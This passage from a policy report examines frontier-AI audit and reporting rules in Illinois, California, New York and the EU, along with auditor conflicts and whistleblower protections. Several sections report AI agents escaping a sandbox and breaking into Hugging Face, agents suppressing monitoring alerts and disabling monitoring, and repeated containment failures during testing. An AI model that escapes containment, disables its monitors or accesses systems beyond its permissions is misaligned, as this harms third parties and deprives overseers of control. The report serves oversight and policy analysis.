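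Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The developer can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. On a plain reading, officials who ask to see the report also get a redacted version. However, another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom of information requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some. The audit terms don't require the developer to show the full report to its board.

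Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Even for a company that just meets the law's revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so companies will probably worry more about having to publish a bad report.

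The Illinois audit does not have to come before deployment. If a developer releases a model in March without its safeguards review and the auditor arrives in December, customers will have had the model for nine months. The audit can therefore deter a company from skipping its own checks and can expose the omission afterwards, but it is not a check that each release must pass first.

### California's optional auditors and the White House Accord

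California took a lighter approach. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing them, for instance over conflicts of interest or false statements in their reports.

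Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law can't be read as making an audit a condition of developing or deploying AI in California, and the Office of Senator McNerney, who sponsored the bill, calls the framework voluntary. Developers may still want an audit for their own protection. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is relevant evidence, although it doesn't settle the case. A company could tell the jury that a competent outsider had approved its controls. The plaintiff could presumably use an unfavourable report against the company, which might deter some companies from getting an audit.

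The other bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. It regulates auditors but does not require developers to hire them. According to AGORA's summary, *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a March 2026 version prohibited conflicts of interest and provided for reports of auditor misconduct.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 covers the companies that matter most, but it is voluntary. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other major developers committed to having independent external auditors. Such a commitment means little until someone specifies the standard the auditors will apply.

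| Rule | Must a developer have an audit? | Standard | Must the audit precede deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028, if it is large enough | The Act's duties, including the developer's own framework | No |
| California SB 813 | No | Controls needed to comply with state law | No |
| California AB 1405 | No, it registers auditors | Rules for the auditors' own conduct | No |
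| White House Accord | Signatories have promised to have auditors | No common standard reported | No such condition reported |

Federal law could go further. According to DLA Piper, a discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act" would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that large developers would have to hire. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. The Illinois bill lets a developer comply by following a federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits that are at least as strict in substance.

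### How much an audit can establish

Two auditors can both report finding no serious problems after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and access | A claim it could support | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months. API access to several versions, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled testing to bring out, and practice that departs from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
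| 2, moderate | Months. Deeper access to the main systems, plus safety cases, decision records, past incidents and staff interviews | The company followed its release rules for this model, and its test results can be reproduced | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years. Full access to models and training data, and authority to examine any decision | There was no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
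| 4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even assuming it is trying to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered level 4 infeasible and level 3 very difficult at best, though they thought both might become possible during 2027 if investment began soon. They call the cost estimates highly uncertain.

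METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level 1. Its embedded team at Anthropic is closer to level 2 and could stay longer than that level requires, but the team isn't allowed to see model architecture, so it falls well short of level 3.

An auditor under the Illinois bill will probably need level 2 access. At level 1, an auditor mostly trusts what the company says about itself, while at level 2 the auditor starts to check whether the company's practice matches its policy. The bill doesn't specify a level. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase with a settled meaning in accounting but not in AI. A company that wanted a cheap audit could look for an auditor who thinks best practice requires little.

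An accurate audit can also give a misleading picture of a company if it covers only some of its models. A developer's public model may have excellent safeguards while an internal version with wider permissions has few. An unreleased OpenAI model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so an audit limited to the public product could have given the company a clean report that week. Findings can also go out of date if engineers loosen a filter or give the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and they want the conclusion to lapse when one of those conditions changes. This would make an annual report more useful, because readers could tell eleven months later how much of it still applied.

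The levels are a largely untested proposal. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be natural candidates for this kind of work. Nobody has yet shown that two teams working at the same level would reach the same conclusion about the same company, though Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring this.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Under the Illinois bill, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. California's designated organisations can likewise accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess. The Illinois bill forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent crude bribes, but an auditor may still be lenient with a developer in the hope of being hired again the next year.

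Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Traditionally, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to randomly assign 233 of 473 plants to new rules for two years, while the other 240 continued under the old ones.

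Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, instead of letting each plant choose its own, and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians later measured the same pollutants at a random sample of the plants, so an auditor who invented a figure risked exposure. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings were suspiciously clustered just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The difference also appeared among auditors who worked under both sets of rules, which suggests that incentives mattered more than individual honesty.

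Emissions at plants under the new rules then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, mainly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Those plants had the most to fear from the regulator, which could punish serious violations once it knew about them. Honest reports might have changed very little if nobody with that power had read them.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or pay for accuracy caused most of the effect. A reformer who copied only one of these changes might get a much smaller effect.

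### What carries over to AI

An AI auditor who depends on the client for future work faces the same temptation as an auditor in Gujarat. A state could instead pay auditors from a pool funded by a fee on every large developer, and have a public body assign them. Illinois would have to change its law to do this, because it currently requires developers to retain their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues also think it is not enough to ban fees that depend on the audit's result. They want progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, and at level 3 they would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

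Random assignment is harder in AI, which has few companies and auditors, than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants with broadly similar chimneys. A random draw might give an AI developer an auditor that has no biologist or that already works for a rival. The public body could instead draw from a list of qualified firms without conflicts of interest, but for some audits there might be only one such firm.

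The biggest difference between pollution audits and catastrophic-risk audits is that only pollution readings can be checked by measuring again. Particulates have a legal limit and an instrument to measure them, and a second technician who visits soon afterwards should get a similar number. Catastrophic risk has no agreed measure, and the catastrophe an auditor is worried about has never happened. If two auditors disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, a third person can't settle it with a better instrument, and nobody can pay an auditor based on the accuracy of such a judgement.

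But much of an audit concerns facts that a second team can recheck, such as whether the SAG got the Capabilities Report before the decision, whether staff paused a training run within 30 minutes of an alarm, and whether the stored version of the model gets the score in the company's report. If an auditor misreports ten facts like these and another team rechecks one fact in five at random, the chance of catching at least one error is about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An auditor who knew this would have good reason to report the facts accurately, even if the final judgement about risk remained open to argument.

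### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

An auditor can face pressure from sources other than the audit fee. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

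Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group the previous December, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture employees and an Accenture practice dedicated to the model. A finding that Claude was unsafe could therefore damage a product that another part of Accenture helps customers use.

A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are not settled, and says it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. This is a reasonable case for trying several arrangements, but it doesn't address the evaluators' objection to starting with a business partner.

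Accenture's size is a better argument for using it. METR has six people at Anthropic, and a consultancy can put far more staff on a large job. Accenture can also afford to lose a client. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often consider an auditor's independence doubtful when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. Anthropic's payments would almost certainly fall below either threshold at Accenture, but they might exceed it at a small specialist firm.

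But that test leaves out the business Accenture could lose elsewhere. Accenture's executives care how many Claude projects the company sells, and they decide who runs Faculty, even if Faculty's researchers may not care about those sales. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict of interest when it audited Enron while also selling it consulting services. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the other work that auditors could do for companies they audited. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to keep assurance and consulting strictly apart for the same reason. The evaluators' letter has the stronger argument, because even if Faculty does the work scrupulously, readers of a favourable report would have no way to tell.

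It is unclear whether Accenture could also serve as Anthropic's auditor under the Illinois law. The engrossed bill bars a "financial interest in the other party" without defining the phrase. Owning shares would surely count, but lawyers could argue either way about whether a joint business group does. Illinois should settle the question before 2028, because the big consultancies are among the few firms with enough staff for this work and are likely to have other business with AI developers.

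### The supply of qualified auditors

An AI auditor needs people who understand model testing, security, corporate governance and the alignment of AI systems, plus specialists in subjects such as biological weapons. Many of those who qualify own shares in a developer, and if the company is private, they can't always sell them quickly when they leave. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but let other team members hold them if they disclose it. Recent former employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question.

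Auditors also have very few potential clients. If a firm audited six developers and earned the same from each, with no other work, each would provide nearly 17 per cent of its fees, above even the 15 per cent benchmark. The firm would need a seventh client or other kinds of work to meet that benchmark. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit, but this would weaken one of the standard protections in a field that may need it more than any other.

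If an Illinois auditor put as much work into each of the ten subjects in a developer's framework as METR put into its study of research acceleration at Anthropic, one annual audit would take more than five person-years. Most of the subjects are probably easier than METR's question, so this estimate is likely too high. But a third of that work would still occupy nearly two skilled people for a year at every large developer.

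Fear of lawsuits could make the shortage worse. Auditors have far less money than the companies they examine, and a developer might sue over an honest report that hurt its sales or share price. Auditors might then refuse to audit the most dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow accepted standards, designed carefully so that someone remains liable for harm within the audit's scope.

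They also suggest accrediting auditors, with separate endorsements for specialists, and training academics to do some of the work. Large professional firms could manage an audit and hire smaller groups to run the technical tests. That would add staff quickly, but it would make conflicts of interest like Accenture's more common, so somebody would have to check the firms' other contracts.

California's criteria for designating auditors are due on 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audit requirement begins. Developers choosing their first Illinois auditor in late 2027 may therefore have no state-designated organisation to pick from.

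## Reports to regulators

An auditor under the Illinois law will at least read a developer's internal records. The other laws on catastrophic risk require less. Under them, the developer assesses the risk, writes down its findings and sends them to a public authority, which may ask questions or seek a penalty. The officials who read the report don't work for anyone building or selling the model, so they are more independent than an internal committee. But they start from evidence that the developer selected, and in the United States they can't delay a release.

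### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It uses the same computing threshold and definition of catastrophic risk as the Illinois law, and most of its duties apply only to developers above the same revenue level.

Like the Illinois law, SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework on ten subjects and comply with it. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A developer that closed its catastrophic-risk team would have to explain the closure under this rule only if it changed the framework, so a developer whose framework never mentions the team could close it without publishing an explanation.

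SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new model "before, or concurrently with" deployment. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. No official has to read the report before the model is released. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only by the company's staff needs no such report.

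A separate provision of the law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to the office. They are confidential and exempt from public records requests. If staff start using a model in the first week of a quarter, the office may first read about the risk almost three months later. At the pace of releases that Gomez and colleagues cited, the next model would be nearly ready by then.

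Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to report, makes a materially false or misleading statement, or breaks its own framework.

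### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the law

OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, and California's incident rule did not clearly require OpenAI to report it to the state. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. No one has reported such harm from the break-in.

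One category in SB 53 requires no injury: a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and KQED concluded that this exclusion covered OpenAI's test. That reading is debatable because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the state would still have had to show deception. The models exploited a flaw in an internal service that fetched software, and the model that escaped had no monitor to deceive.

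OpenAI published its account on 21 July anyway, within days after Hugging Face, the victim, announced that it had found the intrusion. That announcement made silence difficult. A developer faces no such pressure when an escape harms nobody outside the company. KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and noted that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others does not show that they had none.

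### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. But developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

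The reports will also go to a different recipient, a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and pay fees that cover its costs. The department has broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It might use these powers to specify what a risk summary must contain, which SB 53 leaves mostly to the developer.

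New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that was stronger than the law the state ended up with. The bill would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have let the state's attorney general see the unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed a replacement modelled on California's law.

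California's strongest proposed checks did not become law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, writing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A draft of a later bill, SB 53, required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the final text does not. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong and had worked to produce a bill the governor would sign. The compromise became law, and New York copied much of it within months.

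### The European rules

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) gives the details. It is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that gives companies one way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, so it must show by other means that it complies.

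A signatory adopts a framework and confirms it at least two weeks before putting the model on the European market. The framework must define risk tiers, describe the safeguards the company would need at each tier, and estimate when its models might pass the highest tier they have reached so far. A regulator applying this measure to OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework could have asked the company about the missing safeguards for Critical models long before Astra needed them.

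The company then assesses the model fully before release and sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report. The report sets out the tests, the remaining risks and the company's reasons for going ahead, and includes a few randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Those samples give officials some raw evidence, which they do not get under either American law. The full report is due by the day of release, though a company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more working days if it has sent an interim version. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the whole process went far beyond current industry practice.

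Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they searched early and still found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few qualified evaluators are available, developers may often be able to use this second exception honestly. A developer could also make it easier to use by offering terms that good evaluators would refuse.

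The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Hugging Face break-in seems to fall under the five-day deadline. It is less clear how the rule applies to a test that involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, since the Act's duties mostly cover models on the market.

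| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California | Model with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main content | Framework, release report, summaries of risk from internal use, incidents | The same, plus a disclosure statement | Framework, Model Report, serious incidents |
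| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | The public; Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal use | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
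| Anything required before deployment? | A published report, by the moment of release | The same | A full risk assessment and a framework, then a report or interim report by release |
| Can the authority block deployment? | No | No | It does not approve releases in advance, but can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Must the developer have a risk team? | No | No | No, but the Code separates risk monitoring from research |

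A company with $20 billion in annual sales could be fined $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California.

### Who has to write the report?

The three regimes require a developer to produce documents that a catastrophic-risk team would normally write, but none requires it to have such a team. SB 53 comes closest by requiring a framework that covers "internal governance practices". One employee who collected paragraphs from the biology, cyber and self-improvement leads could satisfy that requirement, provided the framework described the arrangement and the company kept to it.

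The European Code goes further by describing four jobs that a company can assign to meet its measure on responsibility. These closely match the three lines model with a board above it. Executives who run research or products own the risks they create. A different executive, who must not also be responsible for research or product development, monitors and assesses those risks. Someone else, supported by internal audit, provides assurance, and a board committee or similar body oversees the process.

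OpenAI's July arrangement does not clearly fit this division of roles. Mia Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, so under the Code she could own the risks but could not be the executive who monitors them. Saachi Jain runs only safety, but she reports to Glaese and may not qualify as the member of senior management the Code expects to do the monitoring. OpenAI may have named someone else in the documents it sends to the AI Office. If it hasn't, the Office has good reason to ask who monitors the risks.

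Without an independent author, a report to regulators repeats the view of the people who built the model. Suppose a developer's biology lead runs a weak test, in which the model fails to give useful help with a pathogen. The lead's manager wants to release the model in two weeks and accepts the result. The company then writes in its transparency report that the model showed no significant ability in biology. That conclusion follows from the test result, and every statement in the report is accurate, but an official who reads it will wrongly think the model was tested well. A catastrophic-risk team might have asked how hard the testers had tried. The official can't check this, because he or she has neither the transcripts nor access to the model.

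The ban on misleading statements would not cover this either. SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the ban mainly applies to companies that know their statements are wrong. METR found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration of the company's research, but a lawyer for Anthropic could defend the wording as a fair summary of an uncertain estimate. Outsiders found the discrepancy because they read the private version, which SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to send to the state.

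### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have the power that California and New York lack, since no airliner can carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design. But the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the checking when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes led to the shareholder case against Boeing's directors.

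The FAA has delegated certification work for decades. It used to appoint individual engineers at manufacturers, who dealt directly with the agency's specialists. Under a scheme Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected the employees who acted for the FAA, and they reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked under this scheme, and an FAA office with a little over 40 staff oversaw them.

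Information that reaches a regulator may not reach the officials who need it, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that flight-test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not.

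In its final report of September 2020, the transport committee of the House of Representatives identified a more direct failure. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the software and judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees with such duties, in which 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

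Domain leads at an AI developer are in a weaker position than those Boeing employees, who had a formal duty to represent the regulator. A biology lead who drafts part of a Model Report works only for the company. The FAA also had detailed technical requirements and engineers who could check a design against them, whereas an AI developer chooses its own thresholds and designs many of the tests. Giving California the power to block a release would therefore help less than it seems if all the evidence still came from the developer.

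Still, there are good reasons to delegate. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than the FAA could, and commercial flying became much safer during the decades when the agency relied on people like them. When Congress changed the law in December 2020, it kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individuals a manufacturer selects and prohibited managers from interfering with their work. An AI law could copy both rules by letting a regulator approve the person who signs a developer's risk report and protecting that person from dismissal for a negative finding. SB 53 already protects some employees who raise concerns, but it gives nobody the job of representing the state.

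### Do the authorities have people who can check?

The FAA's oversight office was small compared with Boeing's operation, but it had aerospace engineers. California's reports go to an emergency agency that usually handles wildfires, earthquakes and floods. It is well placed to coordinate a response if a model disables a power grid. It is less likely to notice that a company's test for sandbagging is worthless, and SB 53 doesn't require it to hire people with the expertise to do so. The law requires the agency to review incident reports but gives it no power to inspect a developer or test a model.

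New York chose a department that already examines financial companies. Its staff know how to read a control manual and check whether people follow it, which would help them notice if nobody at a developer combines the biology and cyber results. They will still need model testers, and the fees from developers should pay for some, provided the department can match what developers offer those testers.

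The AI Office has much stronger powers, including the right to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It could therefore hire a group like Apollo Research for a hard technical question. But in a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, the independent experts who had chaired the Code's drafting warned that the office needed many more people. They backed a proposal for 100 staff in its AI safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. They added that its staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following frontier developments.

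The workload could grow quickly. The chairs drafted the chapter assuming that only five to 15 companies would face these duties, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. With 100 staff, the safety unit would have ten people per company if it oversaw ten companies, but only one person for every two models if it had to follow 200 models. The chairs urged the Commission to change the threshold and to limit the duties to risks that exist only at the frontier.

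Britain's AISI has been held up as the model for recruitment. It paid far more than government normally does, sent recruiters to California and hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AISI has some of the best testers but no regulation to enforce, so it depends on developers' cooperation. The offices that receive mandatory reports, meanwhile, may struggle to judge them. California could reduce this mismatch cheaply by sharing developers' confidential summaries of risk from internal use with federal testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SB 53 already allows the state to pass incident reports to the federal government, but the clause does not mention these summaries.

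### Enforcement in Brussels and Washington

The European Commission's powers over the largest models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission has started by requesting information. A company that gives false answers risks a fine, so these requests are stronger than the voluntary questionnaire METR relied on when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The EU AI Act keeps the answers confidential, though, so outsiders can't tell how searching the questions are. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

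In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole AI industry. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, says the investigation followed the Hugging Face break-in, though Axios reported in September that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident. The agency polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can examine whether a company kept its promises to customers. It does not approve AI models, and Myrow notes that its investigations can take years.

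In August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the break-in. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) cited Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 "attacker actions". They also demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. When a developer has no independent team keeping its own records, investigators' ability to reconstruct who knew what may depend on such a demand.

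### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September 2026. Later that month he served a subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI's company and its Foundation in San Francisco. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

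California's complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about how carefully it did so. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the two legal claims. The first relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that unsafe testing was a public nuisance because its possible harm to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighed its social value.

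Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53. That law's incident rule fit the Hugging Face break-in poorly, while the older laws let the state challenge the testing itself. A later finding might fit SB 53 better. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says the complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so deceptively, outside a test designed to provoke it, and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI had 15 days to tell the state. Because the reports are confidential, the public can't tell whether it did.

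Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK points out that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and a swarm that broke into another company could each count as one incident, so the total is a better guide to how often containment failed than to how much harm followed. The complaint does give some serious examples, including access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June and administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

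OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to target his company alone for a problem that every leading developer had found. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards, and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. His point about other developers has some force, because Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests. A company that looks for incidents and reports them also gives prosecutors more evidence than one that doesn't look. But if OpenAI did promise the public strict controls that it didn't have, its competitors' failures are no defence.

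The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, as quoted second-hand in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can give several briefings without handing over any raw logs. If an attorney general with a subpoena had to sue to get more detail, an emergency agency that receives quarterly summaries is unlikely to get it either.

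The penalties alone are unlikely to worry OpenAI much. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. Counting every misleading statement separately could make it much larger. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works. An order to improve monitoring would apply before the next model's release, which the fines for late or missing reports can't guarantee.

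California also has a financial interest in the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI-related venture capital in the state reached $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The attorney general still sued OpenAI, but this interest may make legislators and governors less willing to let an official block a release.

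Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery in the case, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, could also produce a fuller account of what happened. Because the Foundation is a defendant, the state could ask for the Safety and Security Committee's papers and learn whether anyone had warned its members before the break-in. The public might see some of that evidence at a trial, but much less if OpenAI settles first.

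## Employees who raise concerns

A regulator who reads a developer's risk report can't see what it leaves out, but an employee who ran the tests behind it may know. The public heard about the reported end of OpenAI's Preparedness team because people spoke anonymously to the Financial Times. Employees know more about a developer's models than most outside auditors do, but they also have more to lose because the company can dismiss them.

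In a company with a catastrophic-risk team, objecting to a launch is part of somebody's job. A tester with a worrying biology result takes it to a manager whose job is to look for such results. If the team's members move into the development groups, the tester may report to a manager who wants to release the model. The tester then has to drop the matter or go over the manager's head, so raising a concern, which used to be routine, becomes a personal risk.

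### Whom SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing employees for certain reports and from using contracts or policies to silence them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two tiers of protection. Any employee can report a violation of SB 53, such as the company skipping a step that its published framework requires. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. Under the text of the law on FindLaw, they need reasonable cause to believe that there is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but they don't have to be right.

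Members of a catastrophic-risk team would almost certainly be covered employees. LawAI finds it unclear exactly who else qualifies, and breaking up a team leaves more people whose status is uncertain. An engineer who spends one day a week on biology tests and four days improving the model might have to go to court to find out whether the law applies. These provisions do not protect contractors, because legislators removed them from the bill, according to the California State Assembly. This excludes many of the outside red teamers whom developers hire to attack their models.

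Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous reports. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company updates the employee on its investigation every month and, at least once a quarter, shares the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. Employers must also give staff written notice of their rights every year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

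An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can award legal fees to an employee who wins, but someone who has lost a salary and unvested shares may have to wait years for a verdict.

### Where a warning can go

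Suppose an employee who tests models for biological risks at a large Californian developer learns that the company tested an early version of a model but described it in the safety report as the final one. The employee could report this to several people, and how well they are protected would depend greatly on whom they told.

| Route | What can happen to the warning | Protection under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
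| Manager | The person responsible for the launch decides whether to pass it on | Yes |
| Anonymous internal line | The company investigates and tells directors within the quarter | Yes, plus anonymity |
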